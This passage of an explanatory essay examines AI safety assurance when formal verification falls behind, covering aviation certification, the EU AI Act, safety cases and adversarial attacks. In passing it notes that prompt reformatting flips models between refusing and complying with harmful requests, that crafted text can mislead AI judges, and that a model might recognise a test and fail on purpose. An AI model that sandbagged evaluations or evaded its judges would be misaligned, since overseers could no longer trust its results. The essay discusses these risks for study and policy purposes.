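The plan also depends on AI systems to help write the specifications and world models, and a proof checker can't catch omissions in either. Ammann therefore says the benefit from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI models are. The programme's open questions, as Ammann lists them, include whether those models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

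## What would follow if verification stayed behind?

This section assumes that verifiers keep improving, with AI systems writing more of the proofs, but can never verify the networks people rely on most at the time. Some consequences are already visible, because nobody can verify the largest networks today. Others are inferences about what will happen as people give such networks more responsibility.

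### Critical decisions that rest on tests

People already use AI in critical settings without proof. Levy and Perl mention lending, criminal investigation and automatic braking. They also cite a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that small changes to a prompt's format made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. A model could therefore pass a safety test and fail the same test when the prompts are formatted differently.

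In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that its software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that the safety driver wasn't watching the road. Nobody could have proved that the car would recognise her, because there is no specification for recognising pedestrians. But engineers could have required the ordinary software to brake for any detected object in the car's path, whatever its label, and proved that it would.

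Such failures will presumably do more damage as AI systems get more authority. But systems without proofs may still cause fewer accidents than the people they replace.

### Choosing between accuracy and provability

Developers of image classifiers already have to choose between accuracy and provable guarantees, since certified training can lower accuracy by almost 40 percentage points. Aviation companies face a similar choice. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, reported that some applicants were moving back towards symbolic AI because of high safety standards.

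A design that can be proven robust may be less safe than one that can't. Suppose a detector with proven robustness misses 2 percent of pedestrians, and an unproven one misses 0.1 percent. In 100,000 encounters, the first would miss 2,000 people and the second 100. The proven detector would be the better choice only if the small input changes covered by its proof would otherwise cause a great many accidents. No regulator is known to have forced a carmaker to make this trade, but a rule that required proof of robustness and ignored accuracy could do so.

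### A narrow proof taken for a general one

Researchers proved several properties of the original collision avoidance networks, which could still let aircraft collide. The researchers had stated clearly what they proved, but a buyer who heard only that the networks were "formally verified" could easily have expected more.

No known accident has happened because someone misread a proof in this way. The risk would grow if verification stayed behind, because developers under pressure to show proof would tend to prove whatever properties their tools could handle, and those might have little to do with how the system is likely to cause harm.

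### Attackers and AI judges

A defender has to exclude every input that makes the network fail, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a network has 10,000 weak spots of equal size and its developer repairs 99 percent of them. Random inputs will then cause failures a hundred times less often, but an attacker can still use any of the remaining 100 weak spots.

Attackers keep this advantage despite the hardness theorems. Finding a violation is NP-complete, so any fast search would fail on some networks, but an attacker can move on to others. Researchers have found adversarial examples easily since 2013. It remains uncertain how often attackers will use them against critical systems when simpler methods, such as stealing a password, also work.

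AI systems also produce far more text and code than people can read, so developers use other models to judge it. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that text designed to mislead these judges can succeed, and that a committee of different models is harder to mislead than a single model.

A committee helps most if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10 percent of the time. Models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. A proof assistant doesn't have this problem, but it can only check proofs. For a medical answer or a plan, people may have to rely on judges as unproven as the system they are judging.

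### What aviation accepts

Aviation regulators require more evidence the more harm a failure could do. They rate each function from level A, if its failure could be catastrophic, to level E, if its failure would not affect safety. A level A function may fail at most once per billion hours. Developers of ordinary aircraft software usually provide the required evidence without a full proof, by tracing the code to written requirements and testing it thoroughly.

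Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why this doesn't work for neural networks. Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. Coverage, a standard measure of how much of the code the tests have run, also stops being useful. Testers of ordinary software measure it because code that no test has run could contain anything. In a neural network, every input uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100 percent coverage.

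EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which means evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in how a network learned. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They then test the network on separate data and estimate how much worse it could do on new inputs. If some risk remains, EASA suggests monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional backup when something goes wrong.

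The monitor also has to detect when the network leaves the conditions it was tested for. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car in thickening fog. The car has to detect the fog and also determine how it affects safe driving. A model that has only learned that fog and collisions often occur together may not be able to do the second.

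EASA has tried formal verification as part of this evidence. *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes its project with Collins Aerospace, completed in 2023, on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground. The project showed that formal methods could help check the network's robustness and intended behaviour, but concluded that the tools needed to scale better. The 2026 competition results for similar Collins networks suggest that proof can already supplement tests for networks of this size.

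In 2024, EASA said that it would initially accept no machine learning for more critical functions, those at levels A and B. An international working group is writing a joint standard for Europe and the United States, and Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the first version would also be limited to levels C and D.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with a single application, a small network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude. The network performs a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendation. Collins described the network and its intended conditions, explained how it had collected the data and trained the network, and supplied test results. The FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could meet its rules.

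The FAA worries that the draft standard puts too much weight on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. It wants them to measure properties of the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. This concern seems reasonable, because a careful process makes a good network more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

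Regulators have begun to go further. Brazil's regulator, Anac (2025), issued a special condition for AI in aircraft when it approved a system for an Embraer plane. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) explores how structured arguments might support even a level A function, using a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway as its example. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of its next concept paper, which adds symbolic AI and systems that operate without a human present.

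Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives for describing a network's operating conditions, but no regulatory guidelines specify tools or methods for meeting them. Developers therefore still have to work out much of the detail themselves.

### The EU AI Act and certified failure rates

The EU AI Act, which applies to many industries, sets requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires a process for managing risks, and Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to Levy and Perl, developers have to document that they meet these requirements, but neither article specifies what form the evidence must take or what failure rate is acceptable. They also cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who argues that most providers certify their own systems. A developer could therefore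 have all the required documents without anyone knowing how often the system fails.

Levy and Perl propose to fill this gap with a certificate. A public authority would first decide what failure rate is acceptable and which variations in the input the system must handle. Levy and Perl compare choosing the failure rate to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for faster travel. The developer would then use RoMA and gRoMA, the statistical methods described earlier, to show that the system's failure rate is below the accepted rate.

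The authority could divide the permitted risk among different conditions, according to how often each occurs. Suppose an automatic brake may fail in at most one in a million cases. Sensor noise is always present, glare affects 5 percent of cases and a scratched lens affects 1 percent. The authority might allow these failure rates:

| Condition | Share of cases | Permitted failures per million such cases | Contribution per million cases |
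|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Glare | 5% | 8 | 0.4 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |

The contributions add up to one in a million. But in a sunnier country where glare affects 20 percent of cases, the total would rise to 2.2 in a million, even though the network hasn't changed and still meets each separate limit.

An advantage of this approach is that anyone with access to the system can check the certificate without seeing the weights. They can repeat the test, and a result outside the published limit would show that the certificate is wrong. A document that says only that a company has a process for managing risk is much harder to refute. Developers would need a new certificate after each major update.

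Like RoMA, the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or rare but catastrophic failures. Its statistical margins may also reject systems that are safe enough. And it needs a number that, according to Levy and Perl, no major jurisdiction has set.

EASA is responsible for turning the Act's requirements into specific rules for aviation and has published a first proposal. In a paper for a meeting of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) said that the evidence should be in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the AI system. If someone fully and independently verifies everything an AI tool produces, the tool may need no approval, much like a model whose proofs a kernel checks.

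### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have turned to another method from older industries, the safety case. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

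A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it down into smaller ones. Suppose the claim is that a model can't help a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack, and the evidence is that it failed 200 test tasks. The safety case then needs an argument for why this evidence supports the claim, which has to address whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether better instructions could have got more out of the model, and whether the model might have recognised the test and failed on purpose. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for going straight from a claim of "no risk" to the evidence, without an argument in between.

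Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise safety cases for frontier models for concentrating on release. Developers test a finished model, find no dangerous behaviour and argue that it is safe to deploy. In aviation, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards before training begins and keep the safety case up to date until they retire the model. Otherwise the safety case could become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

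Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. But engine designers can calculate how thickening a blade will change the stress on it, whereas AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Early evidence is therefore likely to be weaker for a frontier model than for an engine, and the safety case will still depend heavily on tests of the finished model.

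### Is proof necessary at all?

Most engineers have never proved a whole product safe, yet people trust bridges and aircraft. Ford, a speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, described how Collins approached the FAA and sees no need to reinvent safety assurance for AI. Ford thinks engineers should judge a feature by its behaviour and its effect on the whole system's safety. Pilots don't care whether the feature contains a neural network, as long as it works and warns them when it fails.

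Aviation's record supports this view. Levy and Perl repeat a claim from 2011 that no commercial aircraft had crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's main standard. Proof isn't always enough, either. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor reading. The software met its requirements, so a proof that it did would have succeeded.

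The comparison works well for a network with a narrow task, a limited effect and a reliable backup. If the cruising-altitude network gives bad advice, the pilot can ignore it. Engineers can introduce such a network gradually, watch how it performs and give it more responsibility later.

Engineers can generalise less from tests of a neural network than from tests of a beam. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, so one test covers many lighter loads. A network can classify one image correctly and misclassify another that looks identical to people. Engineers can also calculate a beam's strength from its material and shape, but they have no comparable theory for predicting a network's accuracy on inputs unlike its test data.

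Copies of a network also tend to fail together. Bolts usually wear out at different times, so inspectors who find one weak bolt can replace the others before they fail. But every copy of a network has the same flaw from the first day. If a million cars use the same detector and a new kind of road sign confuses it, they will all make the same mistake on the day the sign appears. A second network trained on the same data is a poor backup because it may share the flaw.

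General-purpose models are the AI systems least like traditionally engineered products. A bridge has one task, and its designers know roughly what loads to expect. A frontier model can write code, give medical advice or control other software, and its developers can't list everything that users will ask of it. Testing and experience are still valuable, but some requests come from attackers, and a good safety record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how a model will behave when someone deliberately looks for a failure.

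### What would a proven limit be good for?

The hardness theorems concern worst cases, so a regulator can't use them to identify which trained networks are impossible to verify. A stronger theorem might show that no practical method could ever verify a certain kind of network for the properties that matter. With such a theorem, regulators could stop waiting for a better verifier and reject any claim to have verified such a network completely.

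They could also restrict the most critical functions to verifiable designs. A developer would have to either prove that the network has the required properties or give the final decision to a simpler component that has been verified. Aircraft collision avoidance could meet this rule, because engineers can use small networks, exact decision graphs or a formally verified check that rejects unsafe advisories.

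Nobody can specify a pedestrian detector well enough to meet this rule, but regulators could restrict its use instead. A delivery robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops within 0.4 metres, not counting its reaction time. A simple sensor that detects any object at short range could therefore protect pedestrians even if the detector fails. At 20 metres per second, the robot would need 40 metres to stop, and the sensor would need a much longer range.

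Such restrictions do harm if the unverified system would have saved lives. EASA tries to allow for this in its latest draft, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising it. EASA could lower the assurance required of an AI system by one level if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic.

EASA planned to revisit its 2024 limit on levels A and B as it gained experience with machine learning. If a theorem ruled out verification for one kind of network, more experience with such networks wouldn't make a proof possible. Regulators could then keep the restriction wherever they require proof, and developers would know from the start that they need a different design.
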